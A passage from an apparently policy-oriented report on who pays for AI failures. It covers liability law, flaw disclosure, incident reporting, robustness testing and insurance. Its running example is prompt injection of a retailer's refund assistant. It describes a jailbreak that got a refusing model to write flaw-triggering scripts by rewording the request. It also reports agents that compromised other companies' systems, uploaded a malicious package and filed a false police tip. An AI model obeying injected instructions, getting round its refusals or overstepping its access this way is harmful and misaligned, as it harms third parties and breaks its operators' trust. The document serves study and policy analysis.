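A product is defective if it is less safe than the public is entitled to expect or than the law requires. Judges must consider foreseeable uses, the product's ability to keep learning, and any cybersecurity requirements that bear on safety. A warning is not enough to make an unsafe product safe, so a provider can't avoid liability by stating that its assistant may follow hidden instructions. If a vulnerability makes a product defective, the manufacturer owes no less because a criminal exploited it.

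It is less clear what the public is entitled to expect of a product that nobody knows how to secure fully. Manufacturers can also escape liability by proving that scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. Prompt injection is too well known for this defence to cover a product's general weakness to it, though the defence might cover a weakness to a previously unknown technique.

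Manufacturers are not usually liable for defects that arise after a sale. The directive makes an exception for defects caused by software the manufacturer still controls, including those caused by a failure to supply safety updates. A company that leaves a known vulnerability unfixed will be liable for the resulting damage, although the directive doesn't oblige anyone to issue updates. A court can reduce the compensation if the owner carelessly ignores an update.

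The rules on evidence may matter most for machine learning. A claimant who shows that her claim is plausible can ask the court to make the company hand over relevant evidence, and if the company doesn't, the court presumes that the product was defective. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, she need only show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. She doesn't have to explain how the AI system works, and the company can try to rebut the presumption. These rules would have helped British bank customers in the 1980s, who had to prove a computer fault from outside the bank.

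A manufacturer cannot use a contract to limit what it owes an injured person, so the damages caps and exclusions in standard AI terms have no effect on these claims. Companies can still use contracts to divide the cost between themselves afterwards. The maker of a component also has a defence if the defect comes from the design of the larger product. A model provider would presumably argue that the fault lay in the retailer's decision to let the assistant email order records, and many disputes between providers and deployers will probably be about this kind of decision.

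The directive covers only some kinds of loss and only claims by individuals, so it may change liability for the weekend theft less than it first appears to.

| Loss | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The retailer's refunds, investigation and lost profit | No | Companies cannot claim |
| Time that people spent after the leak | No | A leak is not destruction of data, and breaches of privacy don't count by themselves |
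| A $180 refund that the retailer wrongly refuses | No | Purely financial loss |
| A freelancer's client files, deleted by a hijacked assistant | No | Data used for work |
| Family photographs with no backup, deleted the same way | Yes | Destruction of private data |
| Damage to a home after an attacker turns off a smart heating system in winter | Yes | Damage to property |

The directive would therefore cover nothing in this example. The sister might do better under European data-protection law, which the directive leaves intact. That law gives individuals a right to compensation from companies that mishandle their data. Her claim would be more against the retailer, which held her address, than against the model's provider.

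The directive also exempts free and open-source software that is not supplied as part of a business. A company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for defects in the software. Small software firms can agree with a company that uses their software that it will not recover compensation from them, but the victim can still claim from both.

The European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, to help victims prove fault-based claims, but later withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) talks with Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, about the gaps this left, amid renewed calls for such a law.

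### Which countries have adopted it

Governments must write a directive into national law before a victim can rely on it against a private company. By June 2026 only Hungary had done so, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*. Ten other countries had published drafts: Germany, Finland, Czechia, Slovakia, Lithuania, Croatia, the Netherlands, Denmark, Poland and Sweden. Germany published its act on 27 October, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026). Spain was still at an early stage in late October, according to Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Ireland's government said it would meet the deadline but had not published a draft by 4 December, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Other countries may have finished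 since the June count.

Governments are supposed to adopt the same rules with few variations, but the drafts differ. Finland plans to refuse the defence that science could not have revealed the defect, while Germany and Sweden keep it. A provider could therefore owe damages for a new kind of attack in Finland but not in Germany. Germany has also gone further on evidence by letting its courts order disclosure from companies outside the lawsuit. A customer suing a deployer could therefore ask for records that only the model provider holds, subject to protection for trade secrets.

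Britain has not yet changed its liability law. Its Law Commission proposed in October 2026 bringing software and AI systems under strict product liability, and Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) gives late 2027 as the expected date for a final report. In the meantime, British companies that sell software to EU consumers may face the EU rules.

### What American law already covers

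The United States has no federal statute that assigns these losses, so victims have to rely on older law. Negligence is mostly state law, and in many states a stranger can't recover a purely financial loss. The sister would face this obstacle if she lost only time and money. Victims can also turn to product liability, and judges have started to allow such claims over AI. In Garcia v. Character.AI, a case about a teenager's death, a court allowed a product claim against a chatbot's developer to proceed, according to UIC Law Library. The ruling did not establish that the product was defective.

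The White House prefers lawsuits to new rules. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that experts doubt whether existing law covers AI agents that go wrong on their own.

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in court that the system caused the harm autonomously. The law firm Baker Botts gives its effective date as 1 January 2026. The rule is now section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, which still allows defendants to dispute causation, argue that the harm was unforeseeable, or point to the fault of others.

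AB 316 would hardly affect the weekend theft, because the retailer would blame the thief or the provider, and the law allows both defenses. The law matters more when no outsider instructs the AI. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) recounts that OpenAI acknowledged its own agents had compromised parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI attributed this to models using misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. Under AB 316, OpenAI could not defend itself in a California court by arguing that the agents had acted on their own.

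The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, which may include promising security that a product doesn't have. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the agency had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations, and it later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. It reportedly asked for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. The agency has not announced any finding against either company. The inquiries already put some pressure on providers, because answering a subpoena is expensive, but they don't compensate victims. A Supreme Court decision in 2021 also narrowed the agency's power to recover money for consumers.

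### Bills before Congress

The proposals in Congress would go further, but none is law. The most relevant is the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft by two Democrats and a Republican. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), it would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. The sister is a third party, but the retailer probably isn't, because it is a customer of the provider.

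Whether a prompt injection counts as an unintended action is less obvious. The thief intended the assistant to send him the addresses, but the provider and the retailer did not. The sister would have a claim against the provider, without having to show what testing it skipped, if the final text makes the developer's intention the test, but not if it covers only models that misbehave with nobody prompting them. Most of the bill's measures would take effect after 18 months. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) calls the proposal a floor that states could build on.

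Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have proposed the AI Agent Accountability Act. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, operators would be liable if they knowingly ran an agent that recklessly caused hacking damage. Developers would face criminal and civil liability if they failed to put in reasonable safeguards when they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack. This is close to a negligence rule with criminal penalties. It would suit a case where an attacker turned a programming agent against another company's servers better than one where a refund assistant acted on a false email.

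Two other bills would help people sue developers. According to a one-page summary from the Senate Judiciary Committee, the AI LEAD Act would apply product liability law to AI systems and let private parties and state attorneys general sue for defective design or failure to warn. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers.

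The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for stricter control of AI, has written a model bill that would make developers of the most advanced models strictly liable. The bill would allow class actions and ban forced arbitration and liability waivers, so 2,000 people who each lost $20 could sue together. It would also void contracts that make others reimburse the developer, so a provider that paid the sister could not recover the money from the retailer. Dickinson Wright describes contracts that instead shift liability to customers, such as one large provider's updated terms, which make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes.

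### What happened when banks and shops had to pay

The best evidence that shifting a loss changes behaviour comes from payments, where companies record the exact amount lost to fraud. Two changes since Anderson's comparison of cash machines provide better measurements than it did.

Until 2015, American card issuers usually bore the loss when a thief paid in a shop with a counterfeit card. From October of that year, the card networks' rules shifted the loss to the shop or its bank if the card had a chip and the shop's terminal couldn't read it. Visa reported that by March 2019 counterfeit fraud had fallen by 87% at shops that had upgraded to chip terminals. This figure combines the effects of the chip and the rule, and it leaves out shops that didn't upgrade. The rule gave shops a reason to buy chip terminals, which had until then mostly benefited banks.

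Thieves moved to the internet, where a chip doesn't help. A Federal Reserve study found that fraud on in-person card payments fell from $3.68 billion in 2015 to $2.91 billion in 2016, while fraud on remote payments rose from $3.40 billion to $4.57 billion. Total card fraud rose by about $400 million. Online shopping was growing anyway, so the chip did not cause the whole increase.

Britain had introduced chip-and-PIN cards a decade earlier, and banks there sometimes argued that a customer whose PIN had been used must have been careless. In 2010 Anderson and colleagues at Cambridge showed that a thief could use a stolen chip card without knowing the PIN. A security measure can therefore move losses to customers if courts and banks treat its use as proof that the customer was careless.

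The British reimbursement rule of October 2024 is a closer parallel to prompt injection, because it covers people whom criminals trick into sending money. Like the refund assistant, the victim is authorised to make the payment and makes it because of a lie. Banks must normally refund victims within five working days, up to £85,000, unless the customer was grossly careless or took part in the fraud. The sending and receiving banks each pay half. Under an earlier voluntary code, the sending bank paid most of the cost, so the receiving bank had little reason to scrutinise the thief's account.

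Victims recovered more of their losses under the rule. The Payment Systems Regulator, which made the rule, reported that banks returned 86% of the money lost in the claims it covered during the first three months. Banks returned about 62% of all such losses in 2023, according to the trade body UK Finance. The two percentages cover different sets of cases, so the true improvement may be smaller than the difference between them.

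The evidence that thieves stole less is much weaker. UK Finance counted 20% fewer cases in 2024 than in 2023, but the money lost fell by only 2%, to £450.7 million. The rule was in force for the last twelve weeks of 2024. In the first half of 2025, losses were about 12% higher than a year before, although the number of cases fell again. Banks may have prevented many small frauds but fewer large ones, or the rule may have made little difference to either.

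The rule also delays some honest customers' payments, such as a house deposit or a builder's invoice, because the government gave banks up to 72 extra hours to hold payments they suspected were fraudulent. The regulator had planned a limit of £415,000 per claim but cut it shortly before the rule took effect, after payment companies warned that a few large claims could ruin small firms. The rule does not cover payments sent abroad, which gives thieves a reason to ask for them.

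Chip cards were an unusually easy case for a liability rule because the precaution worked and a card network could tell at once whether a shop had it. No equivalent exists for resisting prompt injection in general, so a rule that rewarded "secure" models would need a test that developers could not simply train for. Some narrower precautions do resemble the chip. For example, anyone can check whether a shop's assistant sends refunds only to the card used for the purchase, and card networks could make a shop without that limit bear the loss when the assistant refunds a thief.

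The British rule doesn't require a technical fix, and its equal split between two banks could be a model for dividing a loss between deployer and provider when nobody can tell which of them could have prevented it more cheaply. But banks are large, regulated and easy to trace, while the retailer's software supplier may have only $100,000. Stolen money is also easy to measure, unlike the harm from a leaked address. If a rule covered only stolen refunds, thieves would have more reason to target the order records, and shops would have no new reason to protect them.

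## How disclosure changes what defenders do

Nobody can shift a loss, by lawsuit or contract, until somebody knows that it happened and why. After the weekend theft, the retailer knows how many refunds its assistant paid, but only the provider can see whether the same email worked on other shops. A researcher may have known about the trick for months. Disclosure takes several forms, which reach different people.

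| What comes out | Who learns it | Decision it can change |
|---|---|---|
| A flaw that a researcher found | The company that can fix it, and later the public | Whether to fix the flaw, and how soon |
| An incident at a company | A regulator, or the people affected | Whether to investigate, and how victims protect themselves |
| A product's score on a robustness test | Buyers and rival companies | Which product to buy, and what to improve |

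### Reporting a flaw in ordinary software

Security researchers developed a routine called coordinated disclosure, in which someone who finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately and gives it a limited time, often about 90 days, to release a fix. The researcher publishes the details once the fix is out or the time has run out. If several companies use the same faulty code, a coordination centre such as CERT at Carnegie Mellon University can pass the report to all of them.

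The threat of publication gives software vendors a reason to hurry. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) measured the effect with records from CERT and SecurityFocus, a site that collected software flaws. Once a flaw was public, a vendor that had not yet fixed it was nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. If a vendor had a 1% chance of finishing a patch each day, publication would cut the average wait from 100 days to about 40. Vendors also responded faster to severe flaws.

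An attempt to check this result with public data was inconclusive. The Shape of Code's *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016), a blog post, analysed flaws from 2001 to 2003 and concluded that patches took about 35% longer when only the vendor knew. But that conclusion seems to be a misreading of the model, in which a positive coefficient means a faster patch. If so, vendors fixed privately reported flaws faster than publicly disclosed ones in 2001 and 2002, and more slowly only in 2003. The model also fits the data poorly. Publication probably speeds up patches, but the factor of two and a half is uncertain.

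### Why a jailbreak is harder to report

A software patch replaces the faulty lines, and the researcher can check that the attack no longer works. After a company retrains a model or adjusts a filter, the researcher can't be as sure, because a reworded jailbreak may still succeed. The original jailbreak may also work on other companies' models, so publishing it after one company's fix could expose the others.

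Many vendors do not accept reports of flaws in their AI products. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies that build AI products and found that 36% had no public channel for reporting any flaw. Only 48 companies mentioned AI flaws. Among the policies that took a position on each type of flaw, 9 of 10 accepted reports of model extraction, in which an attacker copies the model, 10 of 14 accepted prompt injection, and only 3 of 11 accepted jailbreaks.

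Google said that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and may be impossible to fix fully. Meta excluded problems that nobody can reproduce consistently, and Asana excluded those with no measurable effect on security. Some of these reasons are sound, but Google's first one doesn't account for harm outside the session, such as when a jailbroken model helps someone forge an invoice. An economist would expect this pattern, since a stolen model costs the vendor money, while a successful jailbreak mostly hurts somebody else.

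Paying for jailbreaks is also harder than paying for bugs. If a company offers $1,000 per jailbreak, a tester could reword one trick a hundred times and ask for $100,000, although the company would learn little from the last 99 versions. Piao and colleagues found 33 programmes that published rewards for AI flaws. Twenty used the same prices as for ordinary flaws, nine paid more than for most ordinary flaws of similar severity, and four paid less.

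Reporting a flaw to every organization concerned takes a lot of paperwork. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, compared 12 reporting systems and found that only three accept anonymous reports. Someone who finds a flaw affecting Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and reports it to all three and to CERT, has to answer about 30 required questions on four forms. Even so, the companies often lack details they need, such as the model's version or whether the tester reached it through a website or another company's product.

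Longpre and colleagues built a form with six required questions that can send one report to several organisations. The researchers who tried it were reporting real flaws they had found, so it was a fair test of the form's convenience. The form can't make a company act on a report, though. The software maintainers who rejected all five of Shaikh and Montaruli's reports understood them but thought the problem was someone else's responsibility.

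### Safe harbours for testers

Testing a model's safeguards usually breaks the provider's terms, because the tester has to ask for things the provider forbids. The provider may close the tester's account or, in a serious case, sue. A safe harbour is a promise not to punish people who test in good faith, which usually means staying within stated limits, avoiding harm to others and reporting what they find.

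Suppose a tester sees a 1% chance of a legal dispute that would cost her $50,000. Her expected cost is $500, and if the company doesn't pay for jailbreaks, her expected reward is zero. She probably won't do the testing. A criminal faces the same terms but would ignore them anyway, so the threat of legal action mostly discourages the people whose findings would help the company.

Piao and colleagues found safe-harbour clauses in 67% of the policies that mention AI and 18% of the others. That comes to about 54 companies, a fifth of the 264. Even then, the limits can be hard to interpret. One policy bans anything that could harm the company's language models, and a tester could reasonably wonder whether a jailbreak counts.

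*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) recommends safe harbours for good-faith testers and centres that would route reports by subject. Meta, for example, could subscribe to every report about its Llama 3.3 model. An attacker could pretend to be a researcher, but a rule that testers must report promptly and keep no one's data would make this difficult. A bigger weakness is that a safe harbour binds only the company that offers it. If a tester tests a retailer's refund assistant with an email, a promise from the model's provider doesn't stop the retailer from suing, and neither company can bind a prosecutor.

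### The Fable 5 export-control order

In June 2026 the US government received a report of a flaw before anyone had agreed how serious the flaw was. Anthropic had told officials several times that it planned to release Fable 5 on 9 June, and a source close to the company said the officials did not object. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, tested the model that week.

In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, the company's founder, Katie Moussouris, describes Amazon's paper, which she read at Anthropic's request. The researchers gave Fable 5 code with known flaws, and new code with flaws they had planted, and asked it to review the code for security issues. The model refused, but when they asked it to "fix this code", it did. In several manual steps, they turned its output into scripts that check whether a fix works. Defenders need such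 scripts, but a script that triggers a flaw to test a patch can also help an attacker.

Amazon notified Anthropic promptly, according to Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about another subject. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did that day, adding that he was worried about the abilities of every leading company's models. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

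Accounts of Friday differ. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take the models down, and cited a national security threat without further details. Anthropic replied that the trick was simple and worked on other models.

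Shortly after 5 p.m., Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a letter requiring government approval before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign staff. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everyone.

Anthropic objected that applying the same standard to every company would stop almost all new releases. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the company had been "overly confident" and could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access instead of dismissing the finding as isolated. Tom's Hardware (2026) reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said Anthropic had refused to fix the jailbreak.

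Moussouris argued that the finding was not a bypass, because defenders find, fix and test flaws every day. She wrote that removing the model's ability to do this work would make it worse at repairing software. Unlike most of the experts who signed the open letter against the order, she had read the paper, though she saw it because Anthropic wanted her opinion.

Others doubted the government's powers or motives. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground" because Congress never designed these powers for models that the public uses over the internet. Peter Swire, a professor at Georgia Tech, told Scientific American that the real goal was to block the models for everyone, including Americans. CyberScoop reported that Senator Mark Warner asked whether hostility to Anthropic was behind the order. The administration had already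 fought the company over military use of its models, but Sacks denied any connection.

The officials had reason to worry, because Anthropic itself had said that Mythos-class models were too dangerous to release without safeguards. A complete bypass of Fable's filters would have had much the same effect as such a release. But a quick test could have shown that this bypass was not complete, because much weaker models could do what it got Fable to do.

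Talks in Washington had reached an impasse by 16 June. The government approved Mythos 5 for some American organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day with the stricter classifier. Government researchers had tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, considered them extraordinarily strong. Moussouris complained in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* that the fix had slowed defenders, as she had predicted. She also thought other American companies would adopt oversensitive filters to avoid similar orders.

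A company that receives a report like Amazon's now has good reason to treat it as urgent even if it looks minor. It can run the same task on weaker models within hours and send the results to officials before they hear about the flaw from someone else. Researchers can help by including results from weaker models in their reports. Amazon followed the usual practice by telling Anthropic, but officials then heard about the finding by telephone and had no agreed way to judge it.

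The episode could also discourage people from reporting flaws. An Amazon engineer said colleagues were joking that their company had "snitched", while others regretted never getting to use Fable 5. A small security team that depends on a model may keep quiet about a flaw if it could lose access to the model by reporting it.

### A scale for judging jailbreaks

After the order, Anthropic proposed scoring each jailbreak on four criteria and began drafting a shared standard with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The proposal did not include a score for Amazon's finding, but the public accounts suggest roughly these answers.

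| Criterion | Question | Amazon's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far beyond existing tools does the jailbreak take an attacker? | Hardly at all, since weaker models could do the same |
| Breadth | For how many different attacks does it work? | Few, on the evidence so far |
| Ease of weaponisation | How little effort turns it into a real attack? | A simple request, then several manual steps |
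| Discoverability | How easily can someone learn it? | Very easily, since programmers ask for fixes all the time |

The June proposal did not say how to combine the scores, and the choice of method could change the result a great deal. Suppose each criterion is scored from 0 to 3, with capability gain listed first, and Amazon's finding gets 0, 1, 1 and 3. A secret technique that gives experts a large advantage against one kind of target, but takes skill to use, might get 3, 1, 1 and 0. Both total 5, although the secret technique is clearly more dangerous. Multiplying the capability gain by the sum of the other scores would give 0 for Amazon's finding and 6 for the secret technique.

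The people scoring a jailbreak could still disagree about the facts. The provider has a reason to score it low and a rival has a reason to score it high, so an independent centre like CERT would be a better judge than either. Scores would also need updating, because a jailbreak's capability gain falls as other companies release stronger models.

Anthropic promised to monitor the main channels for reporting jailbreaks around the clock and to start work on the most severe jailbreaks immediately. It also opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting flaws, where researchers can submit possible cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5.

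### Reporting incidents to the state

Amazon's finding would not have triggered the new state laws on AI incidents, because nobody had been harmed. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover developers of "frontier models", those trained with more than $10^{26}$ arithmetic operations. The table is based on the text of the Californian law on the legal research site Counsel Stack and on *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, a comparison by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

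| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Starts | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Deadline for a report | 15 days | 72 hours |
| What starts the clock | The developer discovers the incident | The developer determines that an incident happened, or has facts that support a reasonable belief |
| Imminent danger of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to the police or another suitable authority | The same |
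| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| What the public sees | A yearly anonymised summary, from 2027 | A yearly anonymised summary, from 2028 |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The law covers few incidents. A bill analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee lists theft of or tampering with a model's parameters that causes death or injury, actual harm from a catastrophic risk, and loss of control over a model that results in death or injury. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring in a way that shows increased catastrophic risk. "Catastrophic" means more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

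The New York State Senate's text of the RAISE amendment includes theft by false pretences among the acts by an AI system that can create a catastrophic risk. The refund assistant case resembles this, but the retailer's $73,000 loss is too small to count. The theft of 20,000 Instagram accounts through Meta's assistant would not count either. Disclosure under these laws will therefore inform officials about disasters and near-disasters, but it will give a retailer almost no information about the attacks it is likely to face.

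Outsiders need prompt notice of failures even when no attacker is involved. In July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, Fortune reported in October. The tip was marked as spam. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

Anthropic had the model's transcripts, but the police had no record of how the tip came about. A detective who took the tip seriously could have questioned an innocent person within the two months. Warning the police promptly would have let them delete the tip and look for others like it. Neither state law would have required a report, because nobody died or was injured.

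Much of the delay in disclosing an incident can come before the company knows about it. Anthropic described an earlier group of incidents in which models in cybersecurity tests reached real systems. The earliest happened in April, but Anthropic didn't start reviewing the transcripts until 23 July, when it also stopped all such tests. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts*, the company had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. One model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which Python programmers download code. Another attacked a real company's website in four runs. Anthropic says it notified everyone affected.

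Suppose a developer takes 84 days to notice an incident, about the time between late April and 23 July. California's deadline would bring a report by day 99, and New York's by day 87. New York's stricter deadline brings the report 12 days sooner, while checking transcripts every week would have brought it about 11 weeks sooner. A law that starts the clock at discovery can also give a company a reason not to look. New York's "reasonable belief" wording helps a little, because a company cannot wait for certainty before reporting, but the company still has to find the first evidence.

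### What breach-notification laws achieved

Data breach laws are the longest-running example of compulsory notice. California's came first, and 45 American states had one by the end of 2009. Unlike the AI incident laws, they require a company to tell the people whose data it lost, who can then warn their banks or freeze their credit. They also give companies a reason to prevent breaches, since notices cost money and cause embarrassment.

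Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?*, estimated that the laws cut identity theft caused by breaches by 6.1% on average. An earlier version gave 5.7%. Many breaches became public only after a law required disclosure, which made breaches seem to increase, so the researchers could not measure the laws' effect by counting breaches.

Romanosky and colleagues studied data breach disclosure laws using identity theft complaints to the Federal Trade Commission for each state in each half-year from 2002 to 2009, 800 observations in all. States adopted the laws at different times, so the study could compare how complaints changed in states that had just adopted one with how they changed elsewhere. For example, if complaints rose 20% in states without a law and 14% in similar states that had just adopted one, the method would attribute the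 six-point difference to the law. It also adjusts for income, unemployment, population, other kinds of fraud and laws that let people freeze their credit.

The main risk in such a study is that states may adopt a disclosure law because identity theft is rising. Romanosky and colleagues checked whether states with more identity theft passed their laws sooner and found no sign of it. Their measure of identity theft is weaker. Most victims don't know how a thief got their details, so they measured all reported identity theft and attributed the fall to the part that breaches cause. It is therefore not quite clear what the 6.1% is a percentage of.

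*Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (2024) calls the effectiveness of data breach notification laws "far from settled". Kesari's *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* points out that the laws differ in who must receive notice, how likely harm must be before a company has to give it, and whether victims can sue. Their average effect may therefore hide some laws that work well and others that do nothing.

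If the 6.1% figure is correct, and 100 of the 2,000 people in the retailer's leak would otherwise suffer identity theft, notice would prevent about six cases. In 2005 the average victim lost $422 personally, while thieves took $6,383 per victim, mostly from banks and shops. Notice would then save the victims about $2,600 and everyone together about $39,000. If each of the 2,000 people spent an hour responding, at $20 an hour, their time would cost $40,000. A notice that tells people exactly what leaked and what to do, in five minutes, would be worth sending, but a vague one might cost more than it saves.

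This evidence supports a narrow duty to warn whoever can still act, such as the police who received a false tip. After a prompt injection, the retailer's provider could also send the thief's wording to other shops so they could search their inboxes for it. The evidence doesn't show that reports to a state office prevent harm, since the office can't freeze anyone's credit.

### Robustness scores and who picks the test

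Published tests can help buyers before anything goes wrong. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that make a system do what the attacker wants. If two vendors face the same attacks, a buyer can compare their rates. This could ease the market for lemons in security products, where buyers struggle to tell good products from bad. But vendors often choose the attacks themselves, so their rates may not be comparable.

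In July 2026 Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to compare Claude Code with Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The testers wrote 72 situations containing hidden instructions meant to make the agent leak data, commit fraud or help steal passwords, and ran each one ten times. Anthropic published the results when it made auto mode the default.

| System | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, with auto mode | 0% for each model |
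| The latest Claude models with no permission checks | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, with its automatic review | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, with full access | 19.03% |

Several choices made the test reasonably fair. Anthropic did not see the 72 situations beforehand, both agents used the same browser connection, and GPT-5.6 Sol ran at its highest reasoning setting. The testers had tuned the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, so every model tested faced them for the first time. Tuning against a Claude model could have hurt the newer Claude models if they share its weaknesses, or helped them if Anthropic had already trained those weaknesses away.

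The testers also did not adapt their attacks to the models in the comparison, which favoured good scores for all of them because adaptive attackers do far better. The test left out the safeguards in each company's own browser extension, so the results reflect the models more than the products people use. OpenAI had released a new version of its automatic review by the time Anthropic published.

The measured success rate of zero is also less precise than it looks. The test ran each of 72 situations ten times, but those runs were not independent, since an attack that fails once will probably fail again. Counting only the 72 situations, attacks might still succeed in up to about 4% of similar ones. If all 720 attempts had been independent, the true rate would very probably be below 0.4%.

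The average can also hide whether an attack works reliably. Codex's 5.83% is 42 successes in 720 attempts, which could mean that 42 different situations each worked once or that about four worked every time. The second pattern would be worse for the retailer, because a thief who finds one reliable email can send it repeatedly.

A seller can also choose which result to advertise. Anthropic has published several figures for how much gets past auto mode, and it could truthfully advertise any of them.

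| Test of auto mode | Share that got through |
|---|---|
| Prompt injections by Trajectory Labs | 0% |
| Synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, after Anthropic strengthened the check | 7% |
| Dangerous commands from the study with paid testers | 11% |
| Real cases in which an agent had overstepped, in an earlier test | 17% |

These four tests measure different things, and Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the worse figures too. A rival that published only its best figure would look safer. The retailer would learn most from a test that resembles its own use, with emails that ask for refunds, but none of the four does.

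The Apollo Research exercise better shows how a test can improve a product. Apollo, a British company that tests AI systems for safety, shared a set of successful attacks with Anthropic, which strengthened its check against them. Apollo then tried a second set that Anthropic had never seen. The strengthened check caught about half of the attacks in this set that the original had missed, and missed about 2% of those the original had caught. Without the second set, nobody could have told whether the check had improved against new attacks or only against those in the first set.

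Public scores can improve safety when someone other than the seller runs the test. Romanosky and colleagues cite a study of restaurants that had to disclose their hygiene scores, after which inspection results improved and food poisoning fell. A restaurant that cleans its kitchen to pass a known checklist still has a cleaner kitchen, but a model trained on a known list of attacks may be no harder to fool with a new one, so inspectors would need new attacks for each test.

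## What insurers cover, exclude and require

An insurer takes on some of a customer's possible losses in return for a yearly fee, called a premium. Because it pays when a system fails, it has a better reason than most inspectors to test the system properly. It can charge careless customers more, or refuse to cover those who haven't taken certain precautions.

### How a discount can pay for a defence

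The rule that refunds go only to the card that paid costs the retailer $3,600 a year. If a theft like the weekend one happens once every four years, the rule saves $4,500 a year on average. But the retailer has never suffered such a theft and might guess that one happens every ten years. It would then expect the rule to save only $1,800 a year and would leave it out.

Insurance can make this worse. If a policy repays stolen refunds and every shop pays the same premium, the rule saves the retailer nothing. Insurers usually limit this moral hazard with a deductible, which makes the policyholder pay the first part of each loss.

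A discount works better. An insurer that covers thousands of shops can see how often the thefts happen, and it offers $4,000 off the premium to any shop with the rule. The retailer now spends $3,600 to save $4,000, so it adopts the rule. The insurer gives up $4,000 and avoids $4,500 in expected claims. The retailer doesn't need to know how common the thefts are, because the discount reflects that.

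Some defences stay too expensive because insurers have no reason to reward a shop for preventing harm that nobody has to pay for. Stopping the assistant from emailing people about anyone else's orders costs $15,000 a year and prevents $13,750 a year of the retailer's own losses, so an insurer that covers only those losses can't offer a discount large enough to offset the cost. If the 2,000 people whose records leaked could and did claim compensation for their time, the insurer could offer a discount of up to $23,750 a year.

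### Why AI systems are hard to insure

The insurer in that example knew how often the thefts happened, but insurers of AI systems have few past claims to learn from. In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 55 AI threats with the public descriptions of 26 insurance products and exclusions. None of the specialist AI products had a published claims record, and two of the best-known sellers, Armilla and AIUC, had been writing policies for less than two years. Suppose an insurer has 300 customers, and one in 100 suffers a serious loss each year. It should expect three claims in its first year, but has a one in twenty chance of seeing none and about a one in twelve chance of seeing six or more.

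Claims data also goes out of date quickly. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) report in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that the length of the tasks agents can finish alone doubles about every four months. At that rate it grows eightfold over a one-year policy, so the insurer may end the year covering a much more capable agent than the one it priced. Attackers also change their methods during the year.

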